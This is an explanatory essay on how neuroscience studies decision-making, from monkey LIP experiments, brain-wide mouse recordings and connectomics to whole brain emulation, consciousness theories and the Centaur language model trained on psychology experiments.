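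The monkeys could thus apparently do without LIP, the area whose neurons best predicted their choices. Activity can accompany a decision without producing it. Suppose some other region makes the choice and sends the result both to LIP and to the neurons that move the eyes. LIP's firing would then predict the choice very well, but silencing LIP would not affect the choice. Each MT neuron, by contrast, has only a slight influence on the choice and so predicts it poorly, but the monkeys can hardly judge motion without MT.

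A few years later, Shadlen's group at Columbia responded with an experiment on four monkeys, reported in *Deficits in decision-making induced by parietal cortex inactivation are compensated* (Jeurissen, Shushruth and colleagues, 2022). They silenced about 1.5 times as much tissue as Katz's team and followed the monkeys' choices trial by trial. Two monkeys judged which way dots were moving, and two judged which of two flashes came first. In the first 100 trials of the first session, all four chose the target on the affected side less often than before the silencing. The bias faded over a few hundred trials and was nearly gone by trial 500, although the neurons were still silent. In the three monkeys that received muscimol, it also weakened from one session to the next.

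Jeurissen and colleagues conclude that other parts of the brain learned to compensate, and that "causation does not imply necessity". They suspect that Katz's team silenced too few of the relevant neurons, so the rest could quickly take over. Katz's team had looked for compensation within and between sessions and found no sign of it. The newer result is good evidence that LIP normally affects these choices, but not that it computes the tally. Silencing LIP mainly biased choices towards one side, and it had an inconsistent effect on how well monkeys could tell the stimuli apart. The LIP in the other half of the brain was still working, so a clean test of whether LIP computes the tally would probably require silencing both sides.

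Silencing an area is therefore better evidence of cause than recording from it, but it can still mislead. An area may seem unimportant because others compensate for its loss, or more important than it is because silencing it can disturb the areas it connects to. Researchers have begun to combine the two methods. *Distinct sources of decision-related signals in visual cortex* (2026) describes recordings of choice probability in four monkeys before and after silencing nearby neurons, to try to separate signals that contribute to the choice from those that only accompany it.

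*A neural mechanism for terminating decisions* (2023) reports that when researchers silenced part of the superior colliculus, a midbrain structure that helps trigger eye movements, activity in LIP built up for longer and its firing rate just before the decision was more than a quarter higher. This suggests that the model's threshold operates somewhere after LIP, so even in this one task no single area seems to carry out the whole model.

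### Choice signals across the mouse brain

Most of these experiments recorded from one or two areas that researchers already suspected were involved. The International Brain Laboratory, a collaboration of laboratories in Europe and the United States, instead used the same task in 12 laboratories and placed electrodes on a grid that covered half the brain. *A brain-wide map of neural activity during complex behaviour* (Meshulam, Angelaki and colleagues, 2025) reports the results for 139 mice.

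In each trial, a striped patch appeared on the left or right of a screen, and the mouse turned a wheel with its front paws to bring the patch to the centre. A correct turn earned a drop of water. The patch was sometimes faint or invisible, and for stretches of 20 to 100 trials it appeared on one side 80 per cent of the time. The mice were right on about 81 per cent of all trials. They were right on 58.7 per cent of trials with an invisible patch, better than chance because they had learned which side was more likely.

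The laboratories inserted 699 probes into 279 brain areas and detected 621,733 sources of spikes, of which 75,708 passed strict tests for being single neurons. The team tested whether each neuron's firing depended on the side of the patch when the mouse's choice stayed the same, and whether it depended on the choice when the side stayed the same.

Only about 0.5 per cent of neurons responded to the side of the patch in the first tenth of a second after it appeared. About 4 per cent reflected the mouse's choice in the tenth of a second before the wheel moved. These neurons were spread across the brain. Some of the strongest signals came from the midbrain, hindbrain and cerebellum, which many researchers had not associated with this kind of choice, while signals in many areas of the cortex were weaker. Signals related to movement were even more widespread, and the team could estimate the wheel's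 speed from activity in 163 of the 201 areas analysed.

Meshulam and colleagues conclude that their data rule out a model in which only a few brain systems produce a behaviour like this one. That seems too strong a conclusion to draw from recordings alone, since a few systems could make the choice and send it to the rest, as critics suspect happens with LIP. The signals might also reflect preparation for the movement, and the team acknowledge that they can't tell whether different systems contribute differently to the decision. The safer conclusion is that finding choice signals in a single area reveals little about where the choice is made.

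The map is also a composite of many recordings. A probe yielded 108 clean neurons on average, and the laboratories usually used two at a time, so each recording covered a couple of hundred of a mouse's 70 million neurons. Most neural activity was unrelated to the task. Newer probes can record more at once. *Neuropixels 1536 Channel Quad Base probe reveals brain-wide communication underlying flexible sensorimotor sequences* (Chang, Dasgupta and colleagues, 2026) describes recordings from more than 20 regions of the mouse brain using 3,072 channels at a time, though the number of channels is not the number of neurons.

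### Wiring and activity in the same mouse

None of these recordings show how the neurons are connected. To find out, in *Synaptic wiring motifs in posterior parietal cortex support decision-making*, Kuan, Bondanelli and colleagues (2024) first used calcium imaging to record the activity of neurons in the parietal cortex of mice running through a virtual T-shaped maze. Each mouse saw a cue, had to remember it for a while, and then turned left or right. Many neurons were more active on left-turn trials, and many others on right-turn trials.

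The team then preserved one mouse's brain, cut about a tenth of a cubic millimetre of the filmed area into 2,500 slices and photographed them with an electron microscope. In the images, they traced 140 of the neurons they had filmed, 124 excitatory and 16 inhibitory, and found 233 synapses between them.

The connections followed a pattern that the team call opponent inhibition. Excitatory neurons that preferred left turns tended to connect to inhibitory neurons with the same preference, which in turn tended to connect to excitatory neurons that preferred right turns. Activity for one choice therefore suppresses activity for the other.

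A simplified version of their model shows why this might help. Let L and R be the activity of the left and right groups, and suppose each suppresses the other with strength 0.5. If the cue gives L an input of 1 and R an input of 0.8, then:

- L = 1 − 0.5R
- R = 0.8 − 0.5L

The solution is L = 0.8 and R = 0.4. The inputs differed by 0.2 and the groups differ by 0.4, so the circuit has doubled a weak preference. In the team's fuller model, this amplification made left trials easier to tell from right trials despite noise. The team also trained artificial networks to reproduce the mouse's recorded activity without specifying their connections, and the networks developed the same pattern.

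This is the closest anyone has come to linking the wiring of the mammalian cortex with a learned choice, but the sample is small. The finding about excitatory neurons depends on 21 connections, only six of which joined neurons with opposite preferences. The pattern for inhibitory neurons rests on 103 connections but is weak, with a correlation of −0.22, so a pair's preferences account for only about 5 per cent of the variation in how densely the two cells connect. The relationship weakened when the team used recordings made longer before the mouse's death, which suggests that the wiring changes within days. The team did not silence the connections to see whether the mouse's choices changed, so the evidence that the pattern is beneficial comes from models.

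It is also uncertain when rodents need this part of the brain. Katz and colleagues mention an experiment in which rats accumulated evidence just as well with the area silenced. *Selective filtering of relevant sensory signals in parietal cortex* (Bassi, Saxena and colleagues, 2026) cites evidence that mice do need it when the rules linking a stimulus to a response change. If both are right, the area may matter more for learning a new rule than for applying a familiar one. According to *Decisions, decisions! How neurons connect to shape our choices*, in Advanced Science News, it is not yet known whether Kuan's findings apply to humans.

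### Predicting the effect of silencing an area

A model of a decision circuit should also predict what happens when someone interferes with it. In *Biologically informed cortical models predict optogenetic perturbations*, Sourmpis, Petersen and colleagues (2026) tested whether models could do this, using data from an earlier experiment on mice. In half the trials, a device moved one of the mouse's whiskers. A second later a tone sounded, and if the whisker had moved, the mouse could lick a spout for water. The earlier team had recorded neurons during the task and, in other sessions, used light to silence one area of the cortex at a time.

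Sourmpis's team built a network of 1,500 simulated neurons, 250 for each of six cortical areas, and matched each neuron to one in the recordings. They adjusted the connections until the network reproduced the activity and jaw movements of undisturbed mice. Then they silenced each area in the model and compared the change in licking with that of real mice, in sessions that had not been used to train the model.

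The researchers compared two kinds of network. In the generic kind, any neuron could excite or inhibit any other. The biologically informed kind followed rules of the real cortex, including that each neuron either excites all its targets or inhibits all of them, and that inhibitory neurons connect only within their own area. The generic network matched recordings of undisturbed mice better, but it was worse at predicting the effects of silencing. Its predictions of the change in the chance of licking were off by an average of 21 percentage points, compared with 16 for the informed network.

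The two rules about excitation and inhibition accounted for most of the improvement. Making the simulated neurons fire spikes helped only slightly. The informed network had a much larger advantage in an earlier test on artificial circuits, where its average error was 7 points and the generic network's was 48.5. Two of these circuits behaved almost identically until they were disturbed, although only one had connections running back from its second area to its first.

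A sixteen-point error is still large when the only question is whether a mouse will lick. The model also underestimated the importance of three of the six areas, and it combined neurons from many mice instead of copying the wiring of one. The experimenters had recorded only the mice's behaviour during silencing, so nobody could check whether the simulated neurons responded correctly.

### What researchers can measure in people

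Experimenters studying healthy people rely mostly on the methods in the table, because they can't inject drugs into people's brains, add light-sensitive proteins to their neurons or slice their brains afterwards. The table's figures are typical values.

| Method | What it measures | Detail in space | Detail in time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Functional MRI (fMRI) | Blood oxygen, which changes after neurons have been active | Cubes 2 to 3 millimetres wide | Seconds |
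| Electroencephalography (EEG) and magnetoencephalography (MEG) | Electrical or magnetic fields outside the head | A centimetre or more | Milliseconds |
| Electrodes in patients | Spikes of individual neurons | Single cells, usually dozens at a time | Less than a millisecond |
| Electron microscopy of removed tissue | Synapses in a small block | Nanometres | None, because the tissue is dead |

The mapped sample of human cortex has about 57,000 cells per cubic millimetre. At that density, a two-millimetre cube contains more than 450,000 cells, and an fMRI scan gives one number for all of them. If half of Kuan's 140 neurons preferred left and half preferred right, their combined activity could be the same for both choices, and a scanner that measured only the total would not detect the decision. Statistical methods that compare patterns across many cubes recover some of this information, but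 they can't show which neurons carry it or how they connect.

Electrodes can record single neurons, but surgeons implant them only for medical reasons, such as finding the source of epileptic seizures. Doctors choose the locations, the patients have a brain disorder, and experiments must fit around their treatment. The newest probes can record a few hundred neurons at once, and two hundred would be about one in every 430 million in the human brain.

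With these methods, researchers have found signals in people that resemble those in monkeys. *Precision and neuronal dynamics in the human posterior parietal cortex during evidence accumulation* (FitzGerald, Moran and colleagues, 2015) reports ramping activity in a network that included MT and the parietal cortex, in volunteers recorded with MEG during a simple perceptual task. The researchers inferred the ramps by fitting a model of several brain regions to the magnetic fields outside the head, rather than observing them in individual neurons, so the result depends partly on the model being right.

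*Neural evidence accumulation persists after choice to inform metacognitive judgments* models how people notice that they have made a mistake. In the model, a second tally builds up evidence of an error after the response, and the person detects the error only if this tally reaches a threshold in time. The paper links parts of this model to electrical signals recorded from people. Reconsidering an answer is part of what people mean by judgement, and this is a rare case where a model of it has been linked to measured brain activity. But the signals come from very large groups of neurons, and the person is judging only whether a quick response was right.

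### How far this is from human judgement

In *The Neurophysiology of Decision Making as a Window on Cognition*, Shadlen and Gold (2004) argue that we can learn about complex thought by studying simple choices. They point out that the neurons involved accumulate a "weight of evidence" and stay active after the stimulus has gone and before any movement begins. Such mechanisms, they say, could serve many purposes. The argument has some merit, since a juror also hears evidence over time, and "beyond reasonable doubt" works a little like a high threshold.

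The drift-diffusion model does not explain what sets the drift. In the dots experiment, the share of dots moving together largely determines it. But a juror has to work out how much a witness's statement is worth, whether it contradicts another statement and whether the law allows it to count, and this is most of the work of reaching a verdict. A doctor often has to think of the possible illnesses before choosing between them, whereas the model starts with two fixed answers. In a moral dilemma, people may agree on all the facts and disagree about which of them matter. Huk and Meister (2012), in *Neural correlates and neural computations in posterior parietal cortex during perceptual decision-making*, question whether tightly controlled laboratory tasks accurately show even how animals normally turn what they see into movement.

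Researchers have scanned people while they considered moral dilemmas and found regions that become more active. These are correlations, like the ramps in LIP, but at a far coarser scale. To explain such a judgement at the level of circuits, researchers would have to identify the neurons that represent the options and the reasons for them, show how their connections lead to a conclusion, and correctly predict how altering some of those neurons would change the conclusion. Nobody has such an account for any legal, medical or moral judgement, or a complete one for a monkey looking at dots, though researchers can at least silence an area of the monkey's brain and see what the monkey does. No animal can stand in for a juror or a doctor in the same way, so the experiments that showed that some inferences about LIP were mistaken have no equivalent for these judgements.

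## How much neural detail does cognition depend on?

No one is close to explaining a juror's verdict neuron by neuron, but doing so may be unnecessary. Modellers can ignore most of the properties that have proved hard to measure in the worm if judgement depends only on the broad pattern of activity in large groups of neurons, but not if it depends on the exact state of each synapse and receptor.

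### From a brain's purpose to its molecules

David Marr's three levels (the task a system performs, the method it uses and the physical parts that carry out the method) grew out of research on the eyesight of flies. Poggio (2012), in *The Levels of Understanding framework, revised*, recalls that he and Werner Reichardt had distinguished circuits, algorithms and behaviour. Marr persuaded him to replace behaviour with computation, meaning the problem the behaviour solves. In *From Understanding Computation to Understanding Neural Circuitry*, Marr and Poggio listed four levels, counting general mechanisms and hardware separately, and called them "nearly independent". In his later book, Marr illustrated this near-independence with a software engineer, who does not need to know the hardware in great detail.

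The moving-dots experiment illustrates the levels. The task is to tell which way the dots are drifting, quickly and with few errors. According to the drift-diffusion model, the method is to add up evidence until it reaches a threshold. The physical parts are neurons in LIP or elsewhere.

By 2012 Poggio thought it was time to stress the connections between levels. He argued that knowing the task helps experimenters ask the right questions about cells, and that a good theory of the brain should make predictions they can test at every level.

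While Marr wanted to explain brains, Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom wanted to know what it would take to copy one. Their 2008 roadmap for whole brain emulation, written at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, sorts possible models into 11 levels, from coarse to fine. The table matches these with the levels that Marr's followers discuss.

| Level | What a model at this level contains | Roadmap number | Example |
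|---|---|---|---|
| Function | The problem to solve | 1 | Choosing between two hypotheses |
| Algorithm | The steps that solve it | 1 | The drift-diffusion model |
| Network rates | Average activity of neurons or groups, and their connections | 2 to 3 | Creamer's model of the worm |
| Spikes | Individual spikes and the state of synapses | 4 | Shiu's model of the fly brain |
| Compartments | Voltages, currents and ion channels in separate parts of each cell | 5 | BAAIWorm |
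| Molecules | Concentrations of transmitters and proteins, then single molecules | 6 to 10 | No whole nervous system yet |

Level 11 adds quantum effects. Coarse models need little computing power, but their builders must already understand what each part of the brain does. Fine models require less of that understanding because the physics of small parts is better known, but they need far more computing power and data.

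### Where the detail could stop

Sandberg and Bostrom's central assumption is that the brain has scale separation, which means that a simple rule can summarise how small-scale events affect larger-scale ones. Computers have this property, so software can imitate an old computer by copying its bits and operations without simulating the currents in its circuits. Turbulent fluids lack it, since small swirls can change the course of large ones.

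If the brain has scale separation at the level of synapses, modellers could replace the chemistry of each synapse with a rule for its effect on signals. According to the Future of Humanity Institute roadmap, proof that the brain has no scale separation at any level would show that whole brain emulation is infeasible. The roadmap also cites an experiment in which stimulating a single neuron influenced an animal's sensory decision, so small disturbances can sometimes change behaviour.

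That doesn't necessarily rule out a copy. Brains are noisy, and the same person may answer the same question differently on two occasions. Sandberg and Bostrom suggest that a model could be good enough if its errors were smaller than the brain's own noise. By that standard, a copy of a juror would only need to reach a verdict that the juror might have reached.

In an informal poll at the workshop that led to the roadmap, most participants thought that emulation would need a level between 4 and 6. Two were more optimistic about coarser models, and two thought that parts of the model might need level 8 or 9, at least at first. John Fiala, who proposed the scale, thought that level 4 was the minimum needed to capture what distinguishes one individual's brain from another's, but that a full account of what neurons compute would probably need level 6 or finer. These were guesses by people interested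 in emulation, who had no working emulation to check them against.

The neuroscientist Randal Koene later criticised the roadmap in MIRI's *Randal Koene on whole brain emulation* (2014), an interview. He said that it dealt almost entirely with collecting structural data and did not explain how to work out from measurements what rules the parts of an unknown system follow, the step that would show how much detail is needed. Haspel's programme for the worm is an attempt to do this. Zanichelli and colleagues still called the choice of necessary details a "central, unresolved question" in 2025. They recommend measuring as much as possible in small animals and then finding out which features can be left out of a model.

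### Many circuits, one rhythm

A small cluster of neurons in the lobster provides the best-known evidence that much of the detail can vary. These neurons drive stomach muscles with a repeating pattern called the pyloric rhythm, in which three groups of cells fire bursts of spikes in a fixed order. Prinz, Bucher and Marder (2004) simulated a simplified version of this circuit with three neurons and seven inhibitory synapses.

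The team chose five possible strengths for each of four synapses and six for each of the other three, ranging from zero to nearly overwhelming. They also chose five versions each of two neurons and six of the third, with different mixtures of ion channels. They simulated all 5⁴ × 6³ × 5 × 5 × 6 = 20,250,000 combinations.

About 4 million circuits, or 20 per cent, fired in the right order. The team then applied a stricter test, using recordings from 99 lobsters. A circuit passed only if 15 features of its rhythm, such as the length of each cycle and the timing of each burst, fell within the range found in those animals. That left 452,516 circuits, or 2.2 per cent of the total.

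The successful circuits differed widely. All 150 combinations of the three neurons could produce the rhythm with suitable synapses. Six of the seven synapses could have any strength in the tested range, including zero. The seventh, between two of the neurons that follow the pacemaker, had to be weak, as it is in real animals. Even among circuits whose rhythms matched within 10 per cent on all 15 features, most synapses varied over the whole range.

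But almost 98 per cent of the circuits failed the strict test, so the values can't vary independently. Whether a strong synapse preserves the rhythm depends on the neurons in the circuit. In one comparison, Prinz and colleagues kept every synapse the same and changed only the neurons. Some circuits produced the right sequence, others produced it in the wrong order, and in one of them two of the three neurons fell silent. Measuring every synapse perfectly would not have been enough to predict how a circuit would behave.

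*Rhythmic circuit function is more robust to changes in synaptic than intrinsic conductances* reports a more direct comparison, using 100 versions of a similar model that have different values but much the same rhythm. The researchers changed either the seven synapses or the 27 values that describe the neurons' own ion channels, by random amounts of up to 100 per cent. In all 100 versions, changing the channels disrupted the rhythm more. This may be partly because there were 27 channel values to change and only seven synapses. Still, the result is discouraging for anyone who hopes to work from a connectome alone, since a connectome shows the synapses but not the channels.

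A model can show that many circuits would work without showing that animals use them. In *Models wagging the dog*, Nowotny, Szucs and colleagues used their own experiments and models to re-examine the claim that real circuits vary so widely. Prinz's team had some biological support, because researchers had already measured several-fold differences between animals in the channels of the same identified neuron, but the simulations cannot show how much of the possible range lobsters use.

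Mammalian circuits may also be able to work with a range of synaptic strengths. *Degeneracy Explains Diversity in Interneuronal Regulation of Pattern Separation* describes simulations of the dentate gyrus, a part of the hippocampus that helps keep similar memories distinct. The researchers found 47 working networks with widely varying synaptic strengths. Four had similar activity and separated similar inputs about equally well, although in one of the four a whole type of excitatory cell never fired.

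### What degeneracy gives and what it hides

Degeneracy makes a working circuit easier to build. An engineer designing an artificial pacemaker for a lobster's stomach could use any of the 452,516 circuits, and evolution and learning also seem able to produce different circuits that work. A person's ability to judge evidence probably does not depend on an exact set of synaptic strengths. If it did, two people could hardly have the same ability.

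It also makes a particular brain harder to understand. Someone who saw only the rhythm could not tell which of the 452,516 circuits had produced it. *Mapping circuit dynamics during function and dysfunction* explains that this is common because a circuit has many more adjustable properties than its output has features, so many sets of properties must lead to the same output.

Disturbing the circuits can reveal the differences. The same paper notes that injecting current into a rhythmic network shifts its timing by an amount that depends on its hidden connections. The lobster's own neuromodulators can have a similar effect, because they make the pyloric circuit produce a variety of rhythms. Prinz and colleagues point out that fewer of their model circuits might qualify if they also had to respond correctly to modulators. Two circuits can therefore behave alike in normal conditions but differently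 under a drug, in the cold or after an injury. How much detail a model needs depends partly on which of these conditions it has to cover.

### What a few recordings can add

Degeneracy suggests that a wiring diagram leaves a neuron's activity uncertain. In *Predicting neural activity in connectome-constrained recurrent networks*, Beiran and Litwin-Kumar (2025) studied how much uncertainty remains and how recordings reduce it. They used pairs of artificial networks, for which the right answer is known.

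1. One network, the teacher, stands in for a brain. Its neurons are connected in loops, and each has its own properties, such as its gain (how strongly it responds to input).
2. A second network, the student, has exactly the same wiring, but the researchers don't give it the teacher's gains or other cell properties.
3. They adjust the student's cell properties until some of its neurons match the activity of the same neurons in the teacher.
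4. They check whether the student also predicts the neurons it was not fitted to.

A small example with invented numbers shows why the wiring and the recordings are both necessary. On the map, neurons P and Q send signals to neuron R with strengths of 1 and 2, and R adds up what it receives. The gains of P and Q are unknown, and the experimenter can record only R. If stimulating P alone brings R to 0.3, P's activity must be 0.3. If stimulating Q alone brings R to 0.8, Q's activity must be 0.4, because its connection has a strength of 2. Without the map, Q's activity could also be 0.8, with a connection of strength 1. With only the map, P and Q could have any activity.

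In the full simulations, recording a small number of neurons let the student predict the others well above chance, but its predictions failed when it did not have the teacher's wiring. Two of the teachers used real fly wiring, one from the circuits that control a larva's movements and the other from those that track an adult fly's heading.

The number of neurons that researchers needed to record depended on the dimensionality of the network's activity, meaning the number of independent patterns that make it up, and not on the network's size. If a thousand neurons always rise and fall together, their activity has one dimension, and recording one of them is enough to know the rest. Beiran and Litwin-Kumar can also calculate which neurons would be most useful to record next. If this dependence on dimensionality holds in real brains, the recordings needed for a human brain might not have to grow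 in proportion to its 86 billion neurons.

Creamer's fitted model suggests that combining a map with recordings also works in the worm. But the simulated teacher is a much easier case than a brain. The student had the teacher's complete wiring, and the abstract gives no indication that the teacher sent signals outside that wiring, as neuropeptides do. Nobody has a complete wiring diagram of a mammal's brain, and activity during a complicated judgement may have many more dimensions than activity during crawling.

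### Detail that may matter

In many artificial networks, a unit adds up its inputs and applies a simple rule to the total. A cortical neuron does much more. In *Single cortical neurons as deep artificial neural networks* (2021), David Beniaguev, Idan Segev and Michael London used a detailed computer model of a large cortical neuron. They trained artificial networks to predict, to the millisecond, when the model would spike, given the inputs to its branches. This took a network five to eight layers deep. When they removed one type of receptor, NMDA, from the modelled neuron, a network with one hidden layer was enough.

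This finding shows that the neuron responds to its inputs in a complicated way, but not that thinking depends on all of that detail. The brain might use only part of what the cell can do, and many simple units can do the work of one complicated unit. The finding is a stronger objection to comparing brains and artificial networks by counting their units, because a brain with 86 billion neurons may be doing much more than a network of 86 billion simple units.

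Modellers can now fit very detailed neurons to a task. *Jaxley* reports training a network with 64 realistically shaped neurons in its middle layer to recognise handwritten digits. Training adjusted 55,000 ion-channel values and 51,000 synaptic strengths. This removes a practical obstacle to detailed models. But much simpler networks recognise the same digits easily, so the result doesn't show that the detail is useful.

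Better evidence comes from adding or removing one kind of detail at a time and measuring how a model's predictions change, as Sourmpis and colleagues did for licking mice and Lappalainen and colleagues did for the fly's visual system. In both studies, knowing the types of neurons and which others each could influence mattered more than copying the fine timing of their signals. Both tested brief responses to simple stimuli, so neither shows what a long deliberation requires.

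Neuromodulation is the most important detail for modellers to include. Worms missing a single receptor for tyramine chose differently between food and safety. Jain and Lichtman (2026) point out in *From Pixels to Minds* that in larger brains, substances such as dopamine and serotonin can put an entire circuit into a different state, often without any structural change that an ordinary microscope would detect. Tiredness, alcohol and fear also affect people's judgement partly through these chemicals. But a model might not need every molecule to represent these effects. A few numbers that stand for the level of each modulator, and change the strength of many connections at once, might be enough. Few modellers have tried this, and Zanichelli and colleagues list neuromodulation among the mechanisms that most brain models still leave out.

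### Neuroscience on a microprocessor

*Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?* (Jonas and Kording, 2017) used the MOS 6502 chip to test whether the usual methods of neuroscience would explain a system if researchers had every detail they wanted. Enthusiasts had stripped the casing from a nearly identical chip, photographed its surface and traced its connections, much as biologists trace a connectome. This made it possible to simulate every transistor and wire.

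The researchers treated the chip as an animal and three video games (Donkey Kong, Space Invaders and Pitfall) as its behaviours. The simulation was too slow to play the games for long, so they studied the chip while the games started up. The table compares what six methods found with what engineers know about the chip.

| Method | Finding | What engineers know |
|---|---|---|
| Sorting transistors by their connections | Several "types" | There is only one physical type |
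| Removing one transistor at a time | 1,565 removals had no effect, 1,560 stopped all three games, and 385 stopped only one or two | No transistor is specific to a game |
| Comparing each transistor's activity with the brightness of the latest pixel | A few were strongly "tuned" to brightness | The tuned examples had no direct role in setting it |
| Averaging activity over an area | Rhythms like those in brain recordings | The rhythms are by-products |
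| Using one area's past activity to predict another's | Some true influences | It missed one real influence and suggested a false one |
| Reducing all the activity to six patterns | Patterns that matched the chip's clock and its signal for reading and writing | Both signals are real, but they don't explain how the chip computes |

None of this came close to an engineering textbook's explanation that the chip repeatedly fetches an instruction from memory, decodes it and carries it out. Jonas and Kording concluded that neuroscience's present methods might not produce real understanding, however much data the field collects.

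The wiring diagram was still essential for the simulation, which reproduced the chip well enough to run the games. A transistor's output follows a known rule, so the wiring plus that rule was enough. The study therefore shows that transistor-level detail can be sufficient to simulate a system but nearly useless for explaining it. Worm biologists are in a weaker position because they have the wiring but not the rule for each neuron.

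"Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?" caused what John Krakauer, a neuroscientist at Johns Hopkins University, later called a "huge uproar". The obvious objection is that brains differ from chips, which Jonas and Kording discuss at length. Brains are noisy, slow and massively parallel, a typical neuron has far more inputs than a transistor, and evolution does not work like a team of engineers. They answer that many of these differences should make the chip easier to understand, because it has one kind of part, it behaves identically every time, and experimenters can measure and change anything in it.

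The comparison is weaker because brains often tolerate much more damage than the chip did, as the monkeys with a silenced LIP showed. Removing any one of 1,560 transistors, or 44 per cent of the total, stopped every game, because nothing else in the chip could take over. A method that fails on a chip could therefore do better on a brain, where a part's effect may be more graded, although the brain's ability to compensate creates problems of its own. The choice of behaviours was also unhelpful, because starting a video game uses most of the chip at once. Jonas and Kording accept that removing transistors would have been more informative if they could have made the chip repeat a single operation, such as addition.

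### Starting from behaviour or from cells

Krakauer takes this as a reason to begin with behaviour. In 2017 he and several colleagues published *Neuroscience Needs Behavior*, which argued that researchers should analyse what an animal is trying to do, and by what method, before they look for the neurons responsible. He repeated the argument in an interview with the podcaster Jim Rutt, *EP 339 John Krakauer on Why Neuroscience Needs Behavior*. In one of his examples, an animal could locate a sound using either spatial or timing cues. Once researchers know the two options, they can record from neurons to find out which one the animal uses.

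Krakauer doubts that a neural diagram will always be the right kind of explanation. Anyone can follow a diagram of the knee-jerk reflex, from stretched muscle to spinal cord and back, but he asks what the equivalent diagram would be for understanding the word "justice". He thinks some things can be explained only at their own level, as mathematicians explain the proof of Fermat's last theorem by its steps and not by the brain of the person who found it. He regards the worm's connectome as a valuable library for looking up answers to specific questions, but objects to the hope that staring at it will produce explanations.

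Other researchers start from the cells. *Neurobiological reduction* quotes the neuroscientist Semir Zeki as writing that philosophers can contribute substantially to understanding the mind only through neurobiology. The paper distinguishes the modest claim that neurons carry out everything the mind does, which Krakauer could accept, from the radical claim that facts about neurons will explain psychology, which he rejects. The neuroscientist György Buzsáki argues that researchers should study the brain's activity first and derive their concepts from it, instead of searching the brain for categories that psychologists have invented. Poeppel and Adolfi (2020), in *Against the Epistemological Primacy of the Hardware*, think Buzsáki is too pessimistic about linking psychology and neuroscience, and oppose putting the brain first.

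Jain and Lichtman, who map brains, think evolution has left the brain too full of improvised solutions for people to find a simple explanation by hand, and cite the long effort to link the worm's genes, wiring and behaviour. They propose instead that researchers understand a circuit if they can simulate its activity, predict the effects of silencing cells or cutting connections, and generate realistic artificial wiring diagrams. *Deep-learning-assisted simulation of a cortical circuit* (Ito, Haufler and colleagues, 2026) moves towards simulating activity with a model of the mouse's visual cortex, which combines data on wiring, synapses and cell types in about 67,000 simulated neurons. The model was trained only on brief responses to moving stripes, and it then generalised to new contrasts and natural scenes.

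Krakauer would probably say that such a model still lacks an explanation a person can understand. Jain and Lichtman's standard would be enough for someone who wants to predict a drug's effect on a circuit. It would be less useful to a court that wanted to know why a doctor had made a bad decision, because a model can predict a decision without explaining it.

For simple choices, the history so far favours Krakauer's order of work. Statisticians and psychologists had the drift-diffusion model before anyone knew where to look for it in the brain, and it gave experimenters a possible interpretation of ramping neurons. But his claim is too strong for insects, since researchers discovered the fly neuron LT52 from a wiring map. Behaviour-first researchers have also had to decide which behaviour to study. In *But What Behavior?*, Froemke (2026) argues that adaptable animals such as rodents and humans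 may not have a definable set of "natural" behaviours. He suggests measuring outcomes instead, such as which sequences of actions help an animal survive and reproduce.

### Why consciousness may need a different level

Everything so far concerns what a brain does. Whether a copy would also have experiences is a separate question, which may depend on a different kind of detail. The Future of Humanity Institute roadmap distinguishes an emulation that can fill a person's role in society from one that has conscious mental states, and leaves both aside.

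Functionalists define a mental state by what causes it and what it causes. Pain, on this view, is whatever state results from injury and leads to distress and avoidance. If they are right, a model that reproduced the right functions would be conscious whatever it was made of, and would need neural detail only where that detail changed those functions.

Koch and Tononi defend integrated information theory, which ties consciousness to how a physical system's parts affect one another. They compare a person looking at a screen with a digital camera. A camera with a million light sensors can be in a vast number of states, so it holds a lot of information. But each sensor works independently, so cutting the connections between them would change nothing. A person's experience, in contrast, depends on parts of the brain that constantly influence one another. In the theory, a number called Φ (phi)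 measures this integration, and a larger Φ means more consciousness.

Two systems can produce the same outputs but have a different Φ, because their internal connections can differ. Tononi and Koch have argued that even a perfect simulation of a human brain on an ordinary digital computer would not be conscious. The program might copy every neuron, but the theory applies to the computer's physical circuits, which are not connected the way neurons are.

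Consciousness might also require fewer abilities than judgement does. In their 2008 article, Koch and Tononi use evidence from patients with brain damage to argue that people can remain conscious without emotion, language or the capacity to form new memories, which all seem important to good judgement. Under their theory, a machine could decide a legal case as well as any judge and experience nothing. Both their theory and functionalism allow the machine to make the same decisions, so testing those decisions would not show whether Koch and Tononi or the functionalists were right.

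## Can human judgement be reproduced from behaviour alone?

Researchers can train a model on records of human choices without modelling neurons. Whether it reproduces human judgement depends on what counts as success. Success could mean making the same choices as people do on average, making the choice one particular person would make in a new situation, which is harder, or reaching choices by the same process as a person. Records of behaviour are enough to check whether the choices match, but whether the processes match also depends on what happens inside a person's head.

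### Training a language model on psychology experiments

In *A foundation model to predict and capture human cognition*, Binz, Akata and colleagues (2025) rewrote 160 psychology experiments as plain text. Their collection, Psych-101, contains 10,681,650 choices by 60,092 people, who chose between slot machines, compared lotteries, memorised letters or guessed the weather from tarot cards. Each transcript describes the task, then records what one participant saw, which key they pressed and what happened next.

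The team trained Llama 3.1 70B, a language model from Meta, to predict the key presses, and named the result Centaur. They kept Llama's 70 billion adjustable values fixed and added new ones, about 0.15 per cent as many. Training took five days on one graphics processor.

The researchers trained Centaur on 90 per cent of the participants and tested it on the other 10 per cent. Before each choice, the model gives every option a probability. The score is the average of −log(p), where p is the probability it gave to the key the person pressed, so a perfect predictor scores 0. Centaur scored 0.44, the original Llama 0.58, and standard cognitive models that psychologists had built for particular kinds of task 0.56. Since e^(−0.44) is 0.64, Centaur typically gave the key the person pressed a probability of 64 per cent. The table converts the other scores in the same way.

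| Test | Centaur | Original Llama | Cognitive models |
|---|---|---|---|
| New people, familiar experiments | 64% | 56% | 57% |
| A familiar treasure hunt, with magic carpets in place of spaceships | 60% | 53% | 54% |
| Three slot machines (no training experiment had exactly three) | 66% | 54% | 38% |
| Logical reasoning questions (none in the training data) | 19% | 15% | None available |

Centaur beat the cognitive models in all but one of the familiar experiments, and it predicted people's choices better than Llama did in every row of the table. In the last row, though, it may have done no better than chance. The questions came from a law school admission test, which normally offers five answers. If these did too, spreading the probability evenly would give 20 per cent, and Centaur did no better than that.

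The cognitive models were also at a disadvantage. Psychologists usually fit such a model to one person and then predict more of that person's choices, whereas Binz's team tested the models on people whose data had not been used to fit them.

### How much does the task matter?

Someone who has just pressed the same key five times may well press it again, whatever the task. In *Centaur May Have Learned a Shortcut that Explains Away Psychological Tasks*, Xie and Zhu found that much of Centaur's advantage comes from patterns like this. Centaur beat the cognitive models even when the text contained no task. On some other tasks, it did worse than those models when the researchers removed the earlier choices.

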